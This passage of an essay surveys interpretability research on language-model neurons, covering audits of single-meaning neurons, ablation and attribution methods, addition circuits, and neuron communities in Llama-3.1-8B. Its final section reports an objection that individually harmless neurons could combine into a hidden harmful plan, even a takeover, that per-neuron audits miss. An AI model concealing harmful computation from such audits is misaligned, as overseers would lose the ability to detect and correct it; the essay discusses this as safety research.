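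SoLU may also have made some already hard-to-interpret features even harder to find. An audit that only counts readable neurons would miss this effect.

### How weak an activation counts

Cammarata says in a footnote that his percentages depend heavily on how weak an activation an audit counts. For example, one neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump and more weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Another responds strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Counting only strong activations in the smaller sets he has examined more closely, he estimates that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures.

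He also distrusts percentiles, a common way to set the cut-off. If a researcher counts the top 1% of a neuron's activations as firings, the neuron fires on 10,000 tokens in every million. The feature that occurs on one token in 10,000 appears on only 100 of those million, so the neuron's precision can't be higher than 1%, however well it detects the feature. A cut-off at half the neuron's highest activation avoids this problem, but it depends on one extreme value and leaves out more of the neuron's activity.

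Some activations seem unrelated to a neuron's main role only because of the tool used to interpret them. Cammarata found that many of the *Titanic* neuron's supposedly unrelated activations occurred where the next word was "boat". The tool had missed the connection because it used only the preceding text. Adding these cases improves the description, since it now predicts activations that the old one did not, but also lengthens it from "the *Titanic*" to "the *Titanic*, related voyages and technology, or a point where 'boat' comes next".

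### What counts as one meaning

According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. His objection is about whether that longer description has one meaning or three.

Cammarata concedes much of this in the essay. He says the percentages depend on what an observer counts as "one thing", for example whether closely related idioms in two languages are one thing or two. He doesn't think the answer matters much, and considers it more important to know why things share a neuron. He included a number because early reviewers felt lost without one. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he also proposes treating a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings.

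This is a reasonable way to study how a neuron develops, and it fits his account of recursive generalization. But it sets no fixed standard for the 90% figure. If an auditor can group related meanings, the 7% of poles with two related functions could just as well be counted in the 90%.

One way to measure the looseness would be to give auditors some fake neurons, each made by mixing the top examples from two real ones. If the auditors find "one main job" in a fraction f of the fakes, and c is the true share of clean neurons, then the share they report will be

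c + (1 − c) f

assuming that they recognise every clean neuron and that the fakes are as hard to judge as real mixtures. A reported share of 90% would correspond to a true share of 80% if f is 0.5, and only 50% if f is 0.8.

The definition matters more to someone who wants to rule out a hidden function than to someone who wants a rough map of the network. Hindustan Times reports that Nanda also worries about hidden functions, because researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. Suppose a researcher checks 100 random firings of a neuron and finds that all of them fit its description. At the usual 95% confidence level, a second function could still account for up to about 3% of the neuron's firings. If the neuron fires on 0.1% of tokens, that could be up to about 30,000 unexplained firings in a billion tokens.

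### Predicting activations from short descriptions

Tigges and colleagues agree that calling a neuron monosemantic or polysemantic can depend on what counts as a single concept, so they give more weight to whether a short description can predict what the neuron does. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, neurons have most of their effect on later layers when their activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. The stronger the activation, the more the model depends on it and the more accurately a description predicts it. This is a good reason not to reject a description just because it fails on weak activations.

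The upper range still contains many more tokens than a rare feature does, though. If a neuron processes a million tokens, its activation is above the 97th percentile on 30,000 of them, while a feature that occurs on one token in 10,000 can account for only 100. Mixture-of-experts routing narrows the gap by sending similar tokens to the same neurons. But even if a neuron received only one token in 30, including every token with the feature, the feature would occur on just 0.3% of the tokens it received, a tenth as many as the upper range contains. So a short description that covers most of the upper range must refer to something fairly common among the tokens the neuron receives.

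The base rate also matters when interpreting the 95% accuracy that Tigges and colleagues report for their judge model, which had to tell activating passages from random text. If the judge is 95% accurate on both kinds of passage, and 1% of ordinary passages activate the neuron, then out of 10,000 passages it would pick 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron and 495 of the 9,900 that don't. Only 16% of its picks would be right. The description would still be informative, since 16% is far above the 1% expected by chance, but it would be a poor guide to when the neuron fires on ordinary text.

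The simulation test is closer to the method Bills and colleagues used, but it measures the effect on the model instead of a correlation. The 73% repair applies only where the neuron is strongly active, and there the test mainly measures recall. If the simulation also fired on the wrong tokens elsewhere, the 73% figure would not include the resulting harm.

The 95% and 73% figures would be easier to interpret beside the same scores for random directions. The paper includes random-direction baselines in its analysis of what neurons compute, but the abstract gives none for these two figures. If descriptions of random directions scored nearly as well, the results would show mainly that current AI agents are good at describing directions in activation space. A large gap between neurons and random directions would be much stronger evidence for the neuron basis than any of the audit percentages.

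## Whether readable neurons account for the computation

An accurate description of a neuron can still explain little of what the model does. Later layers may not use the neuron's output, or may use it only together with the outputs of many others. Researchers test this by changing activations and measuring the effect on the model's prediction.

### Removing neurons and keeping them

Ablation means setting chosen activations to zero or to a reference value. A group of neurons is necessary for a prediction if ablating the group changes the prediction substantially. It is sufficient if ablating the other neurons leaves the prediction largely unchanged.

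A group can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose two neurons have activations a and b, both equal to 1. If the output is min(1, a + b), removing either neuron leaves it at 1, so each is sufficient but neither is necessary. If the output is ReLU(a + b − 1), removing either neuron reduces it from 1 to 0, so each is necessary but not sufficient.

Arora and colleagues use graded versions of these tests. They call a set of units that matters for a task a circuit, and they give it two scores:

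faithfulness = (m(circuit only) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

completeness = (m(all but the circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

Here m measures how well the model does the task, and "nothing" means the model with every candidate unit ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, confusingly, a completeness of 0, because nothing outside it contributes. Suppose that after "The parents" the full model scores "are" 4 points above "is", and that this lead is 0.5 with every candidate unit ablated, 3.8 with only the circuit intact, and 0.6 with only the circuit ablated. Then faithfulness is 3.3 / 3.5 = 0.94 and completeness is 0.1 / 3.5 = 0.03.

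The reference value affects what these scores measure. Arora and colleagues mostly replace an activation with its average over the task's sentences. This leaves a neuron unchanged if its activation is the same in every sentence, however much the model depends on it, so the circuit accounts only for what differs between sentences. Setting activations to zero also removes the constant part, but it can put later layers in a state that never occurs in normal use.

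### Activation times gradient

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 in total. Ablating them one at a time would take that many runs for a single prompt. Attribution estimates all the effects at once from slopes, which a computer can calculate in one pass backwards through the network:

attribution = h × ∂m/∂h

where h is the neuron's activation and ∂m/∂h is the gradient, the slope of the output score with respect to h. If h is 3 and the slope is 0.2, removing the neuron should lower m by about 0.6. If m is the logarithm of a token's probability, the probability falls to about 55% of its original value.

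The estimate is exact only if m changes linearly as h falls to zero. It fails for min(1, a + b) when both neurons are at 1. The output is at its maximum, so both slopes are zero, and attribution assigns zero effect to both neurons, even though they alone produce the output. Researchers therefore use attribution to choose candidates and ablation to test them.

Arora and colleagues improved the estimate with a method called RelP. Before calculating slopes, RelP fixes the normalisation factor, the attention pattern, and the factor by which SiLU scales a score at their values for the current input. It also halves the slopes wherever the model multiplies two scores. Without the halving, x and y would each receive credit for the full product xy, so the total credit would be twice the product's actual value.

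### Choosing between "is" and "are"

The first task was subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. The sentences followed four templates, some with a distracting noun between subject and verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of sentences, differing in whether the subject was singular or plural, to choose units, and tested the resulting circuits on 40 new pairs. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness.

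These neuron circuits were about as small and as faithful as circuits of SAE latents. Neurons had looked much worse in earlier comparisons because those used the output of the MLP layer, after W_out has mixed the neurons together. Circuits of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of those outputs. The SAE circuits also had an advantage, because they could include the SAE's reconstruction error as a unit, while neuron circuits have no reconstruction error to include.

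The task is narrow. The score compares only two forms of one verb, and because the ablated neurons keep their average values, the circuit doesn't have to account for how the model predicts that a verb comes next. The connections are also much less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of 80%. Nobody can read that many connections one by one, although a person can read 200 descriptions.

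### From Dallas to Austin

Their second task was to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. For Dallas, the model has to go from the city to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues had already found such intermediate steps using transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but approximate MLP layers. Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

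Attribution identified 257 neurons for the Dallas question. The researchers chose 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. For five groups, this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital of a different state. Scaling the "state" group did not change the top answer.

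One neuron in layer 23, described as *the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals*, had a large effect across all 50 questions. Scaling its activation between zero and twice the normal value could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the examples.

This is good evidence that the model works out the state before the capital and that particular neurons take part in each step, but it is weaker evidence that descriptions of single neurons explain the computation. The 23 neurons are only 9% of those that attribution found, and the researchers chose them because they were easy to read. Some descriptions also fit the neurons' roles poorly. One of the "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the description of one "say Austin" neuron is *words ending in "un"*, so a reader could not tell from it that the neuron helps to answer a question about Texas.

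### Twenty-eight neurons that add

Researchers know much more about how the neurons work together to perform addition. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B adds numbers and answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?"

Feucht and colleagues found that when the model works out which month is six months after August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and only later turns 14 into February. The experiments by Engels and colleagues on weekdays had seemed to suggest a different method, in which the model would rotate August halfway round a circle of months. At the position where the model calculates the answer, Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle of months or weekdays until layers 22 to 25, well after the addition in layer 18.

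To locate the addition, they searched for a few directions in the residual stream that carried the answer, then copied the part of the stream along those directions from one prompt to another. When they copied it from "six months after August" into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to output 14. For questions that the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the copied value still produced the correct sum in 63% of cases, so the model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month.

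To find the neurons responsible, Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons in layer 18 whose output columns lay largely within the subspace spanned by those directions. They kept a neuron if the part of its column inside the subspace was more than 0.4 times as long as the whole column. For a random column, this ratio would be about 0.06. This left 28 neurons, or 0.2% of the layer. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero instead reduced it only to 86%.

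The neurons represent a sum n by its position on several circles at once:

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)) for T = 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100

Each period T gives the sum's remainder after division by T. For the question "four hours after 18:00", the sum is 22.

| Period | Position of 22 on the circle | Angle between neighbouring sums |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0° | 180° |
| 5 | 144° | 72° |
| 10 | 72° | 36° |
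| 20 | 36° | 18° |
| 50 | 158.4° | 7.2° |
| 100 | 79.2° | 3.6° |

The circle of period 100 could identify any sum below 100 by itself, but neighbouring sums such as 22 and 23 are very close together on it. They are on opposite sides of the circle of period 2, which only two neurons serve, one for odd sums and one for even sums. When Feucht and colleagues removed just these two neurons, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours.

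The gated design helps with the calculation because each neuron multiplies two scores. In the hours task, neuron 8887 has one template that responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and another that responds when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of 5. The neuron activates strongly only when both conditions hold, in which case the starting hour plus the hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. Other neurons handle other combinations. The neurons' output columns, each scaled by that neuron's activation, add up to a vector that points to the right place on the circle of period 5.

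This result supports the neuron basis, since a small, identifiable set of neurons accounts for most of the layer's computation on these tasks. But the answer lies in the sum of their outputs. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activate one of these neurons would find times of day, months and plain numbers, and might well call it polysemantic. The neuron looks mixed because it carries out one step in a calculation. The list of 28 neurons is probably incomplete. Most of the drop from 95% to 86% came from problems with two large numbers, so the cut-off may have excluded some neurons with long periods.

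### Searching for groups without choosing a task

Both studies began with a task the researchers had chosen. Shilov and colleagues instead searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that repeatedly work together, then asked what the groups do. Their study, like Feucht and colleagues', comes largely from Goodfire, while Arora and colleagues work at Transluce and Stanford.

The search used 10 million prompts, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. For each prompt, Shilov and colleagues calculated every neuron's attribution for the model's most likely next token and kept the top five neurons in each of the first 30 layers. They then linked pairs of neurons that appeared together at least eight standard deviations more often than their separate frequencies would predict. For example, two neurons that each appear on 1% of the prompts would appear together about 1,000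 times by chance, with a standard deviation of about 32, so linking them requires roughly 1,250 joint appearances. An algorithm then divided the network of links into groups of up to 128 neurons, which the researchers call communities.

They tested the communities on another 10 million prompts by setting neurons to zero and measuring the change in the model's predictions. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

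D = Σ p log(p/q)

where p is a token's original probability, q is its probability after the ablation, and the sum runs over all tokens. If the model was originally certain of the next token, D is simply −log q. A divergence of 0.2 then means that the token keeps a probability of 82%, and a divergence of 0.7 means that it falls to 50%.

A community had to pass three tests on the same prompt and the same set of layers:

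- Removing the community gives a divergence of at least 0.7, so it is necessary.
- Keeping it while removing the other MLP neurons in those layers gives at most 0.2, so it is sufficient.
- Removing the community along with those other neurons gives at least 0.7, so the layers matter for this prompt.

Without the last test, almost any group of neurons would seem sufficient in layers that the prediction doesn't depend on. In the last two tests, the researchers also left in place a few "always on" neurons, which ranked among the most important on more than 20% of prompts, whatever the text was about.

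### Six neurons for the word after "an"

One community makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Its main part is six neurons, one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is normally "essential", but removing the six neurons changes it to "crucial".

Of the 20,339 prompts on which the full community passed the tests, 99.7% ended in the article "an", which is a measure of precision. To measure recall, Shilov and colleagues took 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the community was active. Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons changed most predictions very little. When the researchers kept the six neurons and four "always on" neurons and removed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, the median divergence was 0.053.

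Removing every neuron in those layers except the "always on" ones gave a median of 3.15, which is less damage than removing just the six. This may be because the other neurons in these layers favour common words whatever the article is, and the six normally outweigh them.

The researchers then tried keeping each of the 64 possible subsets of the six neurons, on 100 prompts where the community had passed the tests. They held the other neurons in the six layers at zero, except the "always on" ones.

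| Members of the community kept | Mean divergence |
| --- | --- |
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 recovers most of the effect by itself, but removing it from the full group does almost nothing. Shilov and colleagues describe this as redundant voting. It is a less extreme version of min(1, a + b), and it shows that a small effect from removing one neuron is weak evidence that the neuron is unimportant. Removing the French neuron from the largest Pythia model raised the error on French by only 0.2%, perhaps because other neurons substituted for it in this way.

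Redundancy varies between communities. One community of seven neurons copies names from earlier in the text, such as the file name "Delta.exe". Removing one of these neurons, in layer 23, raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

"Sufficient" has a limited meaning in all these results, because the attention layers and the MLP neurons in the other 26 layers continued to work normally. The six neurons account for what their own layers contribute after "an", but not for why the model ranks "essential" above "important".

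### One prompt in ten

Shilov and colleagues found thousands of communities and counted a prompt as explained if at least one community passed all three tests on it.

| Requirement | Share of held-out prompts |
| --- | --- |
| At least one layer, up to 128 neurons | 10.3% |
| At least four layers, up to 128 neurons | 8.7% |
| At least twelve layers, up to 128 neurons | 3.3% |
| At least one layer, up to 16 neurons | 6.7% |
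| At least eight layers, up to 16 neurons | 2.5% |

The layers in each row must belong to a single community. In 3.3% of prompts, a small group of neurons accounts for the contribution of twelve layers, but even that does not explain the whole prediction.

Some of this coverage doesn't depend on having found the right communities. In a smaller run, the researchers shuffled neurons between communities while keeping each community's size and layers. The shuffled communities covered 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones. The 2.9% may still be valid results, since a shuffled community can contain one neuron important enough to pass the tests alone. But only the difference, about seven percentage points, is evidence for these particular groupings.

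The explained behaviours are also mostly simple. Shilov and colleagues had a language model sort a subset of the communities by function. Common phrases such as "each other" made up 31% of the prompts that these communities explained, and suppressing particular words made up another 20%. Retrieval and computation, which includes arithmetic and recalling facts, made up 2.9% of the explained prompts, which is less than 0.2% of all held-out prompts. The labels may be inaccurate, but the gap between the first two categories and the third is large.

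The other 90% of prompts may also have small groups of neurons behind them, because the coverage depended heavily on how the researchers ranked neurons. Ranking by activation size alone, without the gradient, reduced coverage from 9.9% to 2.7% on the same model. Even their best method ranked only 17 of the 28 addition neurons among the top 40 in layer 18, though it did better on weekdays, with 14 of 15. The main search kept five neurons per layer for each prompt, so it could easily split up a mechanism that uses many neurons in one layer.

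The search also covered only the last token of each prompt, so it would miss a mechanism that begins at an earlier token. At each setting, the algorithm put each neuron in at most one community, although a neuron may take part in several. A prompt could also fail because no tested set of layers mattered enough to it, whether or not its computation is sparse. Shilov and colleagues therefore do not treat 10.3% as an upper limit.

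Bushnaq argues in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that a capable model could lose most of its circuits and still predict common tokens fairly well. A small divergence therefore shows that a group of neurons is enough for this prediction, but the ablation may have destroyed a lot of computation that matters for a slightly different one.

Factual recall is the most likely place to find computation that no small group of neurons explains. *stefanhex's shortform* argues that a model retrieves a fact by detecting a combination, such as "Michael", "Jordan" and "sport", and that it must detect more combinations than it has neurons. If so, many facts have to share neurons. Retrieval makes up a small share of the explained prompts, which fits this argument but would also be expected if the search finds frequent behaviours more easily than rare ones. Responding to Cammarata's essay in October 2026, stefanhex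 called it a valuable contribution but said that people greatly overestimate the state of the field.

### Spurious connections between features

Explaining a whole network from the features in a dictionary is similarly difficult. By 2024, researchers had made progress on finding features with SAEs. An essay that year on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, discussed the remaining obstacles to a mechanistic understanding of whole networks. One is that even a perfect dictionary gives misleading connections between features.

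The pentagon of five features in two dimensions shows why. Suppose the network only has to pass each feature through unchanged. The connection from one feature to another is the dot product of their directions, which is never zero in the pentagon. Only five of the 25 connections, those from each feature to itself, are intended. The other 20 exist because the features overlap. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls them interference weights.

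Interference weights affect what the network does, but they don't help it, and someone who tried to interpret them would be looking for a reason for them that doesn't exist.

Accidental connections between features are easy to recognise in the simplest cases. Olah and colleagues trained a network to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions. If all the feature directions have length 1, the 9,900 connections between different features have a typical size of at least 0.2, while the intended connections have a size of 1. The two kinds are much harder to separate when the intended connections also vary in size. Olah and colleagues built a second toy model in which the sizes of the two kinds overlapped, and an SAE latent for base64 in a real language model had shown the same overlap. When the sizes overlap, a weak connection could be either a minor part of the computation or an accident of the geometry.

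Training a second network from a different random start can help distinguish intended weights from interference weights. In Olah and colleagues' toy models, the intended weights tended to reappear while the interference weights changed. Another test is to remove each connection and see whether the network gets worse, but with ten million features there are 100 trillion possible connections. Olah and colleagues suggest approximations that take less computation, such as multiplying a weight by how strongly it is typically used, but they call all their findings preliminary.

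They also explain that avoiding interference weights was the main reason for studying one prompt at a time. Most features are inactive on any given prompt, so most spurious connections carry no signal. However, the resulting account applies to that prompt and may not apply to others.

Using neurons doesn't remove this problem entirely. The connection between two neurons is the dot product of the earlier one's output column and the later one's input weights, both of which are vectors in the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B has 112 neurons for each of the stream's 4,096 dimensions, so their output columns must overlap, and some of the weak connections between readable neurons are probably accidental too.

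### Harmless parts in a harmful combination

Neel Nanda raises a safety objection, reported by Hindustan Times, that a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The example is deliberately absurd, but the logic is sound because accurate descriptions of two neurons don't reveal what the model does when both are active. Llama-3.1-8B has about 105 billion pairs of neurons, not counting larger groups.

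A defender of the neuron basis can reply that a fuller map limits what each neuron could be doing. A combination of neurons has a special effect only if something later in the network responds to it. If a later neuron fires only when pointed objects and socks are both present, the map includes that neuron too, and its description should mention both. Researchers then have to check 458,752 neurons rather than 105 billion pairs. The descriptions also constrain one another. If a neuron described as detecting socks mostly drives neurons described as handling French grammar, at least one of the descriptions is probably wrong or incomplete.

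This reply is strongest when a single neuron detects the combination and has a complete description. It can fail when the information is spread across neurons, as in the addition example. No neuron in layer 18 stands for the sum 14, which exists only as a set of positions on several circles, so a map of each neuron's triggers would not contain it. A list of MLP neurons also leaves out attention layers, which can combine information from different words. If a neuron's description is incomplete, the part that nobody has checked might include a rare but harmful combination.

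A map that included the connections could do better. Researchers could test this by using it to predict the effect of a combination before trying it. Feucht and colleagues made this kind of prediction from their account of addition, which implied that copying the answer to a question about August into a sum would produce 14.
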